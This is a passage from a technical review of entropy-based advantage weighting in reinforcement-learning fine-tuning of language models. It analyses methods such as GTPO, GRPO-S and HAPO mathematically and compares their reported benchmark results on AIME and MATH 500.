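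The sign can still flip when nearly everything in the batch is correct. A correct token with almost no entropy earns close to 1.0, while the average correct token earns 1.1. Once correct tokens make up more than about 95 percent of the batch, the overall mean rises above 1.0 and the confident token gets a negative advantage. (With zeros for wrong tokens, the threshold is about 91 percent.)

Normalising over a batch also removes the extra weight that GRPO gives to rare successes. With one mean and one standard deviation for the whole batch, correct answers to hard and easy prompts get about the same advantage.

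Tan and colleagues defend averaging over tokens with a proof that it gives a less noisy baseline than averaging over answers. The proof treats the rewards of different tokens as independent draws. But in GRPO, all the tokens in an answer share one correctness reward, so a 3,000-token answer provides only one observation of correctness. For fixed answer lengths, the inequality therefore reverses. With two answers of 100 and 300 tokens, weighting by length gives a baseline whose variance is 0.625 times that of a single correctness reward, compared with 0.5 for the plain average. The proof therefore doesn't support averaging over tokens in GRPO, though the method may still be useful for other reasons, such as giving long answers their full influence.

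### GRPO-S, the whole-answer version

GRPO-S applies the same formulas to whole answers. It replaces the token's entropy with the answer's average entropy and compares it with the average for all correct answers in the group. Two correct answers with average entropies of 0.3 and 0.1 receive rewards of 1.15 and 1.05. Wrong answers get the inverse penalty, as in GTPO. GRPO-S normalises rewards over the answers in one group, so a group of only these two correct answers would produce advantages of +1 and −1, the same reversal as under the four-way rule. This would not happen if the training program discarded unanimous groups, as DAPO does.

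GRPO-S also clips by answer, using the average of the probability ratios of all the answer's tokens. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, one token could double in probability and move the average only from 1 to 1.001, so the clip limits drift in the whole answer but barely limits changes to single tokens.

*Entropy-guided sequence weighting for efficient exploration in RL-based LLM fine-tuning* (Vanlioglu, 2025) describes an earlier method that weights whole answers, though it can also work on individual steps. It combines each answer's advantage and entropy into a score, then applies a softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Answers with high reward and high uncertainty get the most weight, and a temperature setting controls how strongly the weights favour the highest scores. Vanlioglu reports that the method improves GRPO's reasoning and sample efficiency. If entropy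 raises the weight of both right and wrong answers, an uncertain error gets a stronger correction than a confident one, which is the opposite of what GRPO-S does.

### Does GTPO have the same optimum as DAPO?

Tan and colleagues present a theorem that GTPO and GRPO-S have the same global optimum as DAPO. Their argument starts from the fact that, at each position, the bonuses only redistribute a fixed total among the correct answers. In the example, 1.16 and 1.04 add up to 2.20, an average of 1.1 per correct answer, and any other pair of entropies would give the same total.

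(The paper also offers a variant that divides by the geometric mean of the entropies instead of the ordinary average. The property fails there: the same two tokens would earn 1.20 and 1.05, or 2.25 in total.)

Two reward schemes with the same total reward can still produce different gradients. Relative to a uniform reward of 1.1, the two correct tokens get +0.06 and −0.06. These differences sum to zero, but each multiplies the gradient of a different token's log-probability, and those gradients point in different directions. Tan and colleagues acknowledge the remaining gradient difference and call it an exploration term. To show that it disappears, they assume that the entropies of correct answers at the same position become equal during training, so that their ratio tends to 1 and each token's bonus tends to the same value.

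Most of the proof depends on that assumption, which we have little reason to expect to hold. Tan and colleagues suggest that entropies will typically approach zero or settle at some intrinsic level. But two entropies can both approach zero while their ratio grows. For example, 0.001 and 0.000001 are both negligible, but the first is a thousand times the second. If the entropies settle above zero instead, entropy will still be higher in an answer that has reached a choice of next step than in one that is halfway through copying an equation.

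The proof for GRPO-S has another gap. When every answer in a group is correct, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies even tiny differences in reward, so the advantages never approach zero, their value in plain GRPO. The proof excludes these groups by assuming that the standard deviation is positive. For wrong answers, the theorem relies on the fact that lowering all their rewards by the same amount doesn't change the best policy, but GTPO's penalties differ from token to token.

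Even if the gradients eventually became equal, early updates would already have influenced which solutions the model kept. Tan and colleagues' own experiments depend on this, since they report that GTPO and DAPO produce models of different quality. The theorem is best read as a limited assurance that, if some policy answers everything correctly, the bonuses give no other policy a higher total reward.

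### Results on AIME and MATH 500

Tan and colleagues trained two models from the Qwen2.5 family, made by Alibaba, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Besides GRPO and DAPO, they compared their methods with a version of DAPO that trains only on high-entropy tokens. The tests were AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH 500, a set of 500 competition problems. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the scores in percent were:

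| Method | AIME 2024, Pass@32 | AIME 2025, Pass@32 | MATH 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 46.3 | 28.9 | 84.2 |
| DAPO | 59.0 | 26.7 | 84.5 |
| DAPO, high-entropy tokens only | 64.1 | 32.0 | 85.2 |
| GTPO | 68.9 | 36.7 | 85.7 |
| GRPO-S | 67.2 | 34.3 | 85.8 |

The paper gives most prominence to the 7-billion-parameter model, where GTPO's Pass@32 on AIME 2024 was 64.9 percent, 29.4 points above DAPO's. The gap is that large mainly because the DAPO run did poorly, scoring below plain GRPO. GTPO beat training on high-entropy tokens alone by about 11 points. On MATH 500, those two methods scored 80.2 and 79.3 percent, respectively.

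Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. The 11-point gain is about three problems, and the 32-billion-parameter model's lead of nearly 5 points over high-entropy training is one or two. Tan and colleagues report no spread over repeated training runs, so differences of this size could be due to chance. The gains also shrink when fewer attempts are allowed. On the strictest of the three AIME 2024 measures, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 34.1 percent with DAPO, 35.2 with GTPO and 35.5 with GRPO-S. The DAPO team's own model of that size reached 50 percent, so the baseline here was weak, perhaps because Tan and colleagues limited answers to 4,096 tokens.

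AIME 2025 is probably the more reliable of the two competitions because, as Cheng and colleagues point out, it took place after the training data for these base models was collected. GTPO beat DAPO on it by 10 points at 32 billion parameters. That gap amounts to three problems, but it is mildly encouraging that GTPO also led on the other measures, including MATH 500, where luck with a few problems matters less.

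In addition to the entropy term, Tan and colleagues added a length penalty that depends on how hard the prompt is. On an easy prompt, a correct answer starts to lose reward once it exceeds a reference length based on the group's correct answers, and it loses 0.5 if it is twice that length. On hard prompts, there is either no penalty or only DAPO's own. On prompts of medium difficulty, the penalty applies to the correct answers if they are the majority and to the wrong ones otherwise.

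This penalty can outweigh the entropy bonus. A correct answer that is 24 percent over the reference length loses 0.12, which is the whole difference between the two correct tokens in the worked example. Tan and colleagues report no run with the entropy term but without the penalty, so the penalty's share of the gains is unknown. Even with the penalty, about a tenth of the answers from GTPO and GRPO-S reached the 4,096-token limit, more than with DAPO. Tan and colleagues interpret this as more thorough reasoning, but an answer cut off before its conclusion is not useful.

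They also varied the size of the bonus. Doubling GRPO-S's entropy coefficient from 0.1 to 0.2 clearly lowered its performance, although every setting they tried still beat their DAPO run. A method this sensitive to its coefficient needs tuning for each new task, and part of its lead may come from having been tuned on this one.

### Adding entropy to the advantage

Cheng and colleagues reach similar preferences with a single line of code. After computing the advantage *A* of a token as usual, Cheng and colleagues add a term that depends on its entropy:

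$$A' = A + \min\left(\alpha H,\ \frac{|A|}{\kappa}\right)$$

With GRPO they set α to 0.4, and with PPO to 0.1. In both cases κ is 2, which produces the cap at half the advantage's size. The term is never negative, so it strengthens the reinforcement of correct answers and softens the punishment of wrong ones:

| Entropy | *A* = +1 becomes | *A* = −1 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | +1.50 | −0.50 |
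| 0.5 | +1.20 | −0.80 |
| 0.01 | +1.004 | −0.996 |

In correct answers, uncertain tokens gain the most, as in GTPO. In wrong answers, confident tokens keep almost their full penalty, while uncertain tokens get much smaller penalties. Confident errors therefore get the strongest correction here too, but only because the other penalties shrink more, as no token's penalty grows. The difference is also much larger than in GTPO, with the uncertain wrong token getting five-eighths of the confident one's penalty, compared with nine-tenths under GTPO.

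The term shrinks as the model becomes more confident. With GRPO, it fell from 10.6 percent of the size of the original advantage at the start of training to 3.2 percent at the end. Cheng and colleagues regard this as a safeguard against a problem in earlier work, where a model rewarded for using words typical of reasoning, such as "wait" and "verify", learned to repeat them without reasoning any better.

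They tested the term on a general 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, its math version, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. On the general model with GRPO, adding the term raised Pass@1 from 10.7 to 11.8 percent on AIME 2025 and from 55.3 to 58.5 percent on MATH 500. It also raised Pass@256 on AIME 2024 from 46.7 to 56.7 percent, or three more problems. The model had reached 66.7 percent before reinforcement learning, so the term recovered only half of what GRPO had lost. With PPO, the Pass@1 gains were larger, between 2.6 and 4.3 points. The Llama model barely improved with GRPO and got worse on AMC 2023, another competition.

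Cheng and colleagues also compared their term with an ordinary entropy bonus. The term did better on seven of eight measures. The exception was Pass@1 on AIME 2024, where the bonus scored 16.0 percent and the term 12.6 percent. Answers also became longer with the term, but not more repetitive.

### What remains after averaging

The tables above show what happens to a single sampled token. The average effect over many samples can be quite different, because the entropy at a position is fixed before the sampler draws a token. Suppose an algorithm adds the same amount *c* to the advantage whichever token comes up. Drawing token *a* then adds η*c*(**1**[*v* = *a*] − π_v) to the logit of each token *v*. Averaged over all possible draws, this is η*c*(π_v − π_v), which is zero. Likely tokens get frequent small pushes, unlikely tokens get rare large ones, and they cancel. (This is also why GRPO can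 subtract a baseline without changing the direction of learning.)

An entropy term therefore changes the average update only if it changes the gap between a token's advantage when the answer is right and its advantage when the answer is wrong. Without the cap, Cheng and colleagues' term is α*H* in both cases, so it should make no difference on average. Their ablation fits this well. With the cap removed, the general model averaged 48.5 percent over the eight measures, compared with 48.4 for plain GRPO and 52.0 for the capped version.

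The cap matters because it depends on the size of the advantage, which differs between right and wrong answers unless the group is evenly split. For a token with an entropy of 2.0 in a group of eight:

| Right answers in the group | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong | Gap under GRPO | Gap with the term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.73 → +2.53 | −0.58 → −0.29 | 2.31 | 2.82 |
| 4 | +1.00 → +1.50 | −1.00 → −0.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
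| 6 | +0.58 → +0.87 | −1.73 → −0.93 | 2.31 | 1.80 |

On average, then, the term strengthens learning at uncertain positions on hard prompts and weakens it on easy ones. Cheng and colleagues do not describe their method this way, but this difference between hard and easy prompts may explain more of their results than the encouragement of uncertain tokens does.

By the same calculation, GTPO's bonus for uncertain correct tokens and its extra penalty for confident wrong ones cancel exactly in the worked example. The uncertain token gets a reward of 1.16 in a right answer and −1.04 in a wrong one, while the confident token gets 1.04 and −1.16. The gap is 2.20 for both tokens, so the average update is the same as with uniform rewards of 1.1 and −1.1.

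They don't always cancel. In a group of eight right and eight wrong answers, one answer in each set might have an entropy of 1.0 at some position while the other seven have 0.001. The gap is then 2.79 for the uncertain token and 2.12 for the others, so GTPO learns about a third faster at the one position that looks like a decision. Its average effect depends on such outliers, and therefore on a doubtful comparison between answers that happen to have reached the same token count.

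The cancellation holds on average and for the first update on a batch, before clipping takes effect. With only sixteen answers per prompt, the extra terms still change the probabilities of individual tokens, and part of that change is noise. The cancellation doesn't extend to GRPO-S, because an answer's average entropy depends on which tokens were sampled. An early choice that leads to uncertain text raises that average, so GRPO-S can reinforce the choice because of the uncertainty that follows it, which GTPO's token rewards never do.

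## Why might these two kinds of answer teach the most?

Li and colleagues give a short reason for each of their four weights. Confident errors expose systematic misconceptions and need strong correction. Uncertain errors are normal while a model explores, so they keep the standard weight. Uncertain correct answers may be lucky, so training should reinforce them. Confident correct answers reflect patterns the model has already mastered, so reinforcing them further risks overfitting. The storytelling experiments can't test these reasons separately, because they switch all four weights on or off together. Later work on mathematics supports giving extra weight to uncertain correct answers more than to confident errors.

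### Do models repeat their confident errors?

Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*, checked how often a model repeats a success or a failure. They took two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and for each chose 20 competition problems that the model solved in 6 to 14 of 32 attempts. From each problem they picked two right and two wrong answers. In every answer they located two stretches of 32 tokens, one with high average entropy and one with low, at roughly similar points in the text. They then cut the answer off just before each stretch and had the model finish it 64 times. The new endings were correct this often:

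| Original answer | Cut before a confident stretch | Cut before an uncertain stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 4B model | 57.8% | 39.0% |
| Right, 8B model | 62.5% | 41.8% |
| Wrong, 4B model | 7.0% | 16.3% |
| Wrong, 8B model | 3.2% | 15.9% |

When the model wrote two new endings from a confident stretch, they typically matched for the first 28 to 30 tokens, whereas endings from an uncertain stretch diverged after 4 to 7. The model was therefore more likely to lose a success that passed through an uncertain stretch and to repeat a failure where it was confident. Both results fit the reasons for giving more weight to uncertain correct answers and confident errors.

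The size of the effect is less certain, since there were only 40 wrong answers per model. In a follow-up with newly drawn wrong answers, endings from confident stretches were correct 15.9 and 10.5 percent of the time, compared with 7.0 and 3.2 percent in the original experiment. Inserting a short cue at the cut, such as "Wait, let me reconsider this step," raised the follow-up rates to 25.8 and 17.4 percent. Many of these failures were therefore still recoverable, but the models seldom abandoned their line of reasoning without a cue.

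A model can be confident in parts of a wrong answer that come after the mistake. If it picks the wrong formula at token 200, the algebra that follows may be correct and almost fully predictable, and restarting anywhere in it will usually lead to the same wrong result. Yeo and colleagues' word counts suggest that this is common. In 2,376 answers from the smaller model, words such as "finally" and "confirm" were common at the most confident positions in wrong answers. These words introduce a conclusion the model has already reached, so a penalty on them falls on the consequences of the mistake.

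The experiment also gives a reason to penalise uncertain errors lightly, because a wrong answer still had a fair chance of recovery at its uncertain points. Penalties at these points also concentrate the remaining probability on tokens that were already likely. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the model samples the third in a wrong answer. With an advantage of −1 and a step size of 1, the third token's logit falls by 0.8, while the other two rise by 0.5 and 0.3. The first token was 1.67 times as likely as the second and is now 2.04 times as likely, although the sample provided no evidence about either. Yeo and colleagues prove that this holds in general for a single step, and that stronger penalties increase the effect.

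### How far does one token move the model?

As the logit formula in the background section shows, a confident token barely moves the logits when it is sampled. For a sampled token *a*, the squared length of the gradient across all the logits is

$$(1-\pi_a)^2 + \sum_{v\neq a}\pi_v^2 \;=\; 1 - 2\pi_a + \sum_v \pi_v^2$$

The sampler draws *a* with probability π_a, so the average of π_a over all draws is Σπ_v². Substituting this gives

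$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla_z \log \pi(a)\big\|^2 \;=\; 1-\sum_v \pi_v^2$$

He, Wu and colleagues (2026) derive the same quantity in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*, where it is the average push on the sampled token's own logit. It is also the chance that two independent draws from the distribution differ. It is 0.059 for the peaked distribution in the background section (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) and 0.75 for the uniform one, about 13 times as much.

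The average understates the difference for a typical confident error. In the peaked distribution, the squared gradient is only 0.0012 for the likely token and 1.92 for each rare token. The rare tokens come up 3 percent of the time but account for 98 percent of the average. A confident error consists mostly of likely tokens, so its gradient at a peaked position typically has a length of about 0.035, compared with 0.87 at a uniform position. A weight of 1.5 reduces the ratio between them only from 25 to 17. When the sampled token has a probability of 0.99, its logit moves in proportion to 0.01, or 0.015 with the extra weight.

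One might expect repetition to make up for this, since the model makes the same confident error again and again. It doesn't. Suppose the result depends on one choice, and the model picks the wrong option with probability 0.99 and the right one with probability 0.01. In 92 percent of groups of eight, every rollout is wrong, so GRPO learns nothing from them. To find the average update, take the advantage as the reward minus the expected reward of 0.01. The wrong option then has an advantage of −0.01 and the right one +0.99, and the wrong option's logit falls on average in proportion to

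$$0.99 \times 0.01 \times (0.99 + 0.01)$$

Inside the brackets, 0.99 comes from reinforcing the right option and 0.01 from penalising the wrong one, so almost all of the correction comes from the rare success. Multiplying the penalty by 1.5 raises the total from 1 to 1.005, so the model unlearns the error 0.5% faster. Multiplying the reinforcement by 1.5 raises the total to 1.495, so the model unlearns it about 50% faster.

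This is a strong argument for rewarding rare successes, but those aren't always the ones that entropy weighting picks out. The entropy at this position is 0.056 nats whichever option the model draws. A token-level scheme that uses Li and colleagues' numbers would treat the right option as a confident correct token and halve its weight. The bracket would fall to 0.5 × 0.99 + 1.5 × 0.01 = 0.51, and the model would take about twice as long to unlearn its confident error. A method that selects tokens by surprisal would notice the rare success, because its surprisal is 4.6 nats. A whole-answer weight depends on the rest of the text, and an answer that leaves the model's usual path may well be uncertain for much of its length. The four-way rule would then enlarge it, as the argument requires. (The example leaves out that positions share parameters and that a model can often repair a mistake later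 in the answer.)

The same arithmetic shows that each token in a confident correct answer has little left to gain, so halving the weight of a single token changes almost nothing. The case for a smaller weight therefore depends on how many such answers there are. A model that does well on easy prompts produces many of them, and their small pushes all go the same way. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) attributes entropy collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages and finds that changing their weight in the loss can control it. This supports a smaller weight as a way to preserve variety, whereas Li and colleagues worry about overfitting.

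The identity doesn't show which tokens should get more weight. Some researchers use it to argue for the opposite weights, because uncertain tokens already account for most of the update.

### How much can the outcome reveal about a token?

A large update is useful only if the outcome depended on the token. He and colleagues ask how the next-token distribution would change if the model already knew whether the answer would turn out right. By Bayes' rule, the probability of token *v* given the outcome *r* is

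$$h(v \mid r) = \pi(v)\,\frac{P(r \mid v)}{P(r)}$$

with everything also conditional on the text so far. If *v* makes success more likely than usual, its probability given success is higher than its ordinary probability, and training should reinforce it. He and colleagues measure the average size of this shift by the mutual information between token and outcome, which is

$$I = H - H(\text{token} \mid \text{outcome}) \;\le\; H$$

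The subtracted term is the uncertainty about the token that remains once the outcome is known. It can't be negative, so the token's entropy is an upper limit on how much information the outcome can provide about the token. This limit is 0.17 nats for the peaked distribution and 1.39 nats for the uniform one.

Suppose two tokens each have a probability of one half, so the entropy is 0.69 nats. If one always leads to a right answer and the other always to a wrong one, we can tell from the outcome exactly which token the model chose, so the outcome carries 0.69 nats of information about the choice. If the tokens are "so" and "thus", the outcome probably carries no information about the choice, even though the entropy is the same. He and colleagues state that high entropy is necessary for a large shift but doesn't guarantee one.

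For most uncertain tokens, the limit must be far higher than the information they actually carry about the outcome. A right-or-wrong outcome contains at most 0.69 nats of information, which all the tokens of an answer have to share. The 1,000-token answer in the background section has 50 uncertain positions of 1.39 nats each, for a total entropy of 69 nats. At most about 1 percent of that can be related to whether the answer is right. The argument is therefore useful for ruling out confident tokens but doesn't help much in choosing among uncertain ones.

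Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CreditFilter*, measured the effect of tokens directly. They define a position's forking value as the variance of the probability of success across the tokens the model might choose next. It splits into two factors:

$$\nu = \Big(1-\sum_v \pi_v^2\Big)\,\kappa$$

The bracket, which also appears in the gradient identity, is the chance that two draws differ. The factor κ is half the average squared difference in success probability between two draws that differ, so it measures how much the choice matters. Since κ is at most one half, a confident position can't have a large forking value. In the example of the confident error, where the choice determines whether the answer succeeds, the forking value is only 0.0099, compared with 0.25 if both options were equally likely.

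To estimate κ, Zhao and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model continue its answers from several alternative tokens at the same position, and compared how often the continuations from each token succeeded. They ranked the tokens of each answer by entropy. In right answers, the top tenth held half of the total forking value and the top fifth held 68 percent. In wrong answers, the top fifth held 63 percent, which is almost seven times as much per token as the rest.

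He and colleagues' limit leaves open whether uncertain tokens matter more on average. In these measurements, which come from one model before reinforcement learning, they do. The pattern is similar in right and wrong answers, which supports giving uncertain tokens extra weight in both and counts against shifting the blame in wrong answers to confident tokens.

### Training on one kind of token at a time

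He and colleagues also tested their argument by training models. They divided tokens into four classes, according to whether the answer was right and whether the token's entropy was above the average for its group. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, using only one class of tokens in each run. Each run lasted 120 steps, with eight rollouts per prompt, on problems from a set of about 40,000. They ran every version twice, tested the models mainly on AIME 2024 and averaged the results.

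In correct answers, training on uncertain tokens worked clearly better than training on confident ones. The model trained on confident tokens needed 5.5 times as many steps to reach the same average accuracy and trailed by 12 percent on Pass@32. Its entropy collapsed, and with 256 attempts per problem it did worse than it had before training. These results support both weights for correct answers.

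Uncertain tokens also helped more in wrong answers. Training on them converged about 1.5 times as fast as training on confident ones and reached a higher average accuracy. He and colleagues explain that confident tokens in a failed answer are often sound, such as the code for a fraction or the words "The answer is". Penalising them adds noise and may damage the model's command of language without correcting the reasoning. If they are right, a token-level scheme like GTPO is wrong to penalise confident tokens more.

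Gradient size probably doesn't fully explain the difference in speed. Zhao and colleagues point out that Adam, a widely used optimiser, cancels any constant scaling of the gradient, so small gradients don't by themselves make training slow. How much of the gradient is useful matters more.

However, the test used only one model, and the figures above come from the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Further tests on the larger AMC and MATH benchmarks also generally favoured uncertain tokens. The experiment compared training on confident wrong tokens alone with training on uncertain ones alone, whereas an entropy weight only makes some tokens count more than others. And because "confident" meant any token with below-average entropy, the class included most tokens, so any confident mistakes were mixed with thousands of harmless tokens. Yeo and colleagues trained other models on all tokens and found that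 shifting the penalty toward confident ones helped.

### HAPO

He and colleagues turned their findings into a method called Hindsight-Aware Policy Optimization (HAPO). It strengthens the update for uncertain tokens and weakens it for confident ones, in right and wrong answers alike:

$$A' = A + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(A)\,\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{H-\mu}{\sigma},\; -\frac{|A|}{\varphi},\; \frac{|A|}{\varphi}\right)$$

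Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of token entropy in the group, and "clip" limits the fraction to the range given by the last two terms. With the settings α = 0.2 and φ = 2, the advantage changes by at most a tenth. In a group with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the advantage ranges from +0.9 to +1.1 for right answers and from −0.9 to −1.1 for wrong ones. A confident token in a wrong answer gets −0.9, a *smaller* penalty than under plain GRPO.

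HAPO's adjustment doesn't cancel on average, unlike the symmetric bonuses in GTPO and in Cheng and colleagues' method. The gap between a token's advantage in a right answer and in a wrong one rises from 2.0 to 2.2 at uncertain positions and falls to 1.8 at confident ones, so HAPO modestly shifts learning toward uncertain positions.

On six mathematics benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 48.6 percent with HAPO, 47.2 with DAPO and 43.8 with GRPO. Two other methods, Cheng and colleagues' entropy term and training only on high-entropy tokens, each averaged 47.9. A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 57.0 percent with HAPO, 55.1 with DAPO and 53.9 with GRPO. DAPO is a fairer comparison than GRPO because HAPO's training runs also used DAPO's looser clipping and its filtering of uninformative groups. Much of HAPO's lead over DAPO on the larger model comes from AIME 2024, where HAPO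 scored 39.8 percent and DAPO 35.7. On AIME 2025 they were nearly level, at 17.2 and 17.1.

He and colleagues also switched the adjustment off for one class of tokens at a time, so that those tokens got ordinary GRPO updates:

| Class without the adjustment | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (full HAPO) | 48.6 |
| Confident, right answers | 48.1 |
| Confident, wrong answers | 47.7 |
| Uncertain, right answers | 47.4 |
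| Uncertain, wrong answers | 47.2 |

Restoring the full penalty on confident wrong tokens lowered the score by 0.9 points, which again suggests that they should be penalized less. However, the differences are small. Changing α from 0.2 to 0.3 lowered the average by 1.3 points, while setting it to 1 lowered it by only 1.0. This irregularity looks like random variation between runs, and the variation is about as large as the effects in the table.

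HAPO's advantage has yet to prove robust, as it did not appear in a rerun by Yeo and colleagues. Averaged over their own six benchmarks, their 4-billion-parameter model scored 24.0 percent with HAPO and 24.5 percent with GRPO, and their 8-billion-parameter model scored 26.8 percent with both. However, their training was much shorter, with 16 prompts per step for 100 steps, so it may have been too brief for a ten-percent adjustment to show.

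### Training only on the most uncertain fifth

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* had earlier taken the preference for uncertain tokens to its extreme. Its team, from Alibaba and Tsinghua University, trained models with DAPO but updated them only on the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. Accuracy didn't suffer, and larger models improved:

| Model | AIME 2024, all tokens | AIME 2024, uncertain fifth | AIME 2025, all tokens | AIME 2025, uncertain fifth |
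|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 33.3 | 34.6 | 25.4 | 26.3 |
| 14B | 45.2 | 50.4 | 38.1 | 42.9 |
| 32B | 55.8 | 63.5 | 45.6 | 56.7 |

When the team trained the 8-billion-parameter model only on the other four fifths, its performance fell substantially. That model did about equally well with the top 10, 20 or 50 percent, while the larger models did slightly worse at 10 percent than at 20.

This is some of the best evidence that most of the useful learning happens at uncertain tokens. It doesn't show whether this holds equally for right and wrong answers, because the mask treats both alike. The models also wrote longer answers, by about a quarter on average for the 32-billion-parameter model and by more than half for the 14-billion one, and the extra length may account for some of the gain.

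Zhao and colleagues found that the result depends on whether one selects the most uncertain fifth of tokens from the whole batch or from each answer. In their tests on an 8-billion-parameter model, plain DAPO scored 24.4 percent on AIME 2024. Training on the most uncertain fifth of the whole batch scored 19.3, while training on the most uncertain fifth of each answer scored 32.2. They suggest that selecting across the batch keeps most of the tokens in long, uncertain answers, which are mostly wrong, and may drop a confident, correct answer completely. The original team's released program, which also selects across the batch, scored 30.2, so other settings matter too. These are single runs, and DAPO's own score had a standard deviation of 5 points across different orderings of the training problems.

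### Many wordings for one thought

Since entropy also counts choices between interchangeable words, extra weight on uncertain tokens might mostly reinforce a style of writing.

An experiment in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* suggests that uncertain tokens aren't all just choices of wording. Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes the sampler favour likely tokens more strongly, reduced accuracy on AIME much more when applied only at positions with an entropy above 0.672 nats than when applied at the other positions. If the alternatives at the high-entropy positions had been interchangeable, the change should have made little difference. Zhao and colleagues' measurements agree with this. κ stayed roughly level across most of the uncertain tokens but was about six times as high for the top 0.25 percent, or about two tokens per answer.

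The problem may grow when a model becomes uncertain overall. Zhao and colleagues suspect that many high-entropy tokens are then interchangeable, so their method returns to equal weights when the batch's average entropy is high. Removing this safeguard lowered accuracy by 3.4 points on MATH 500 and 4.4 on AIME 2025, which is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it.

Uncertain tokens also tend to cluster. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) describes a method that starts new rollouts from chosen points in an existing answer. When the method chose these points by token entropy, they clustered in a short stretch of text, and the pass rate was 12.0. Requiring the points to be at least 10 percent of the answer apart raised the pass rate to 15.3. Choosing them by the entropy of whole sentences worked better still,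 so token entropy evidently missed some of the better places to branch.

A more direct remedy is to measure uncertainty about meaning. Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, sample several answers to a problem and group those with the same final result. The semantic entropy is the entropy of the distribution over groups:

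$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_i P(C_i)\,\ln P(C_i)$$

where *P*(*C_i*) is the share of probability that group *C_i* receives. Suppose four of eight answers conclude 64, two conclude 55, and the others give two further results. If every answer counts equally, the semantic entropy is 1.21 nats. If all eight conclude 55 in eight different wordings, it is zero, however high the token entropy.

Cao and colleagues use this measure to arrange training problems from easy to hard. It can't directly replace entropy in the four-way rule, because all answers to a prompt share the same value. Instead, an answer could count as confident when most answers in its group reached the same result. GRPO already produces the rollouts needed for this method, but the method would ignore differences in reasoning between answers that agree.

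### Lucky guesses

Li and colleagues describe uncertain correct answers as "fortuitous", and a lucky success may rest on bad reasoning. Pure luck is rare in competition mathematics, however. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess is right once in a thousand attempts. When Yeo and colleagues' models restarted a correct answer at an uncertain stretch, they succeeded again in about 40 percent of attempts, so those successes were fragile but not pure luck. A checker that tests only the final answer can still reward a flawed derivation that reaches the right result.

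Luck is a much bigger problem for a judge that chooses between two stories, because a guess is right half the time. Under the four-way weights, an uncertain judge that guesses at random gets an average reward of 0.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.25. A confident judge has to be right 87.5 percent of the time to get the same average (0.875 × 0.5 − 0.125 × 1.5 = 0.25). Training still favours accuracy among uncertain answers, which pushes the judge to improve, but the weights do very little to encourage confidence. They also reinforce whatever analysis preceded a lucky verdict.

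### Wrong labels

A confident "error" may be a right answer with a wrong label. This is more common among confident errors than uncertain ones because confident answers are more often right. Suppose that 2 percent of labels are wrong and that the model is right 95 percent of the time when confident and 50 percent of the time when uncertain. Of every 1,000 confident answers, 50 are wrong and another 19 are right but marked wrong, so labelling mistakes make up 28 percent of the apparent confident errors. They make up only 2 percent of the apparent uncertain errors. If training raises the accuracy of confident answers to 99 percent, the share among confident errors grows to about two thirds, so an extra penalty on those errors would fall mostly on correct answers.

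Plain GRPO is partly protected against this, because it learns nothing from a group in which every rollout gives the true answer to a mislabelled problem. The four-way rule removes that protection. If such a group contains both confident and uncertain answers, training suppresses the correct, confident ones.

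## What does the weighting do to the model's entropy?

Giving more weight to confident errors and unexpected successes can counter entropy collapse if tokens are sorted by their probability. Punishing a confident error then flattens the model's distribution, and reinforcing an unexpected success preserves an alternative. Most weighting rules sort tokens by entropy instead, and when applied token by token, such weights can speed up the collapse.

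### Entropy falls while reward rises

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Cui, Zhang and colleagues trained eleven open models from four families without doing anything to preserve entropy. Entropy dropped sharply at the start and then slid towards zero, while accuracy rose. After 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, the models had lost 73 percent of their entropy and made 76 percent of their eventual gain. This curve fits the results well:

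$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

Here *R* is performance on test problems, *H* is the policy's entropy, and *a* and *b* are fitted constants. When entropy reaches zero, performance reaches *b* − *a*. Cui and colleagues treat this value as a predictable ceiling and conclude that the model gains performance by using up entropy.

The exponential form adds little when entropy is low, because *e^H* is almost linear there. Between 0 and 0.25 nats, the range that Xu and colleagues' model covered, the formula predicts that a model that has lost three quarters of its entropy has made about three quarters of its gain. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) derives the same relation from theory. The derivation is approximate and assumes that the final model earns full reward and that the learning rate decays exponentially.

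The ceiling also applies only to training that does not control entropy. Cui and colleagues' KL-Cov method restrains the tokens that contribute most to the fall in entropy. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for an open-source training library, KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times higher than GRPO did and raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average score from 45.8 to 52.2 percent. A model can evidently gain accuracy while losing entropy more slowly than usual.

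To explain the fall, Cui and colleagues look at how an update changes the logits. To a first approximation, the entropy at one position changes by

$$\Delta H \approx -\operatorname{Cov}_{v\sim\pi}\big(\ln \pi_v,\ \Delta z_v\big)$$

The covariance is positive when the logits of likely tokens rise more than those of unlikely ones, and entropy then falls. Under a policy gradient, a token's logit rises with its advantage, so entropy falls when tokens that are already likely also receive more reward. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training.

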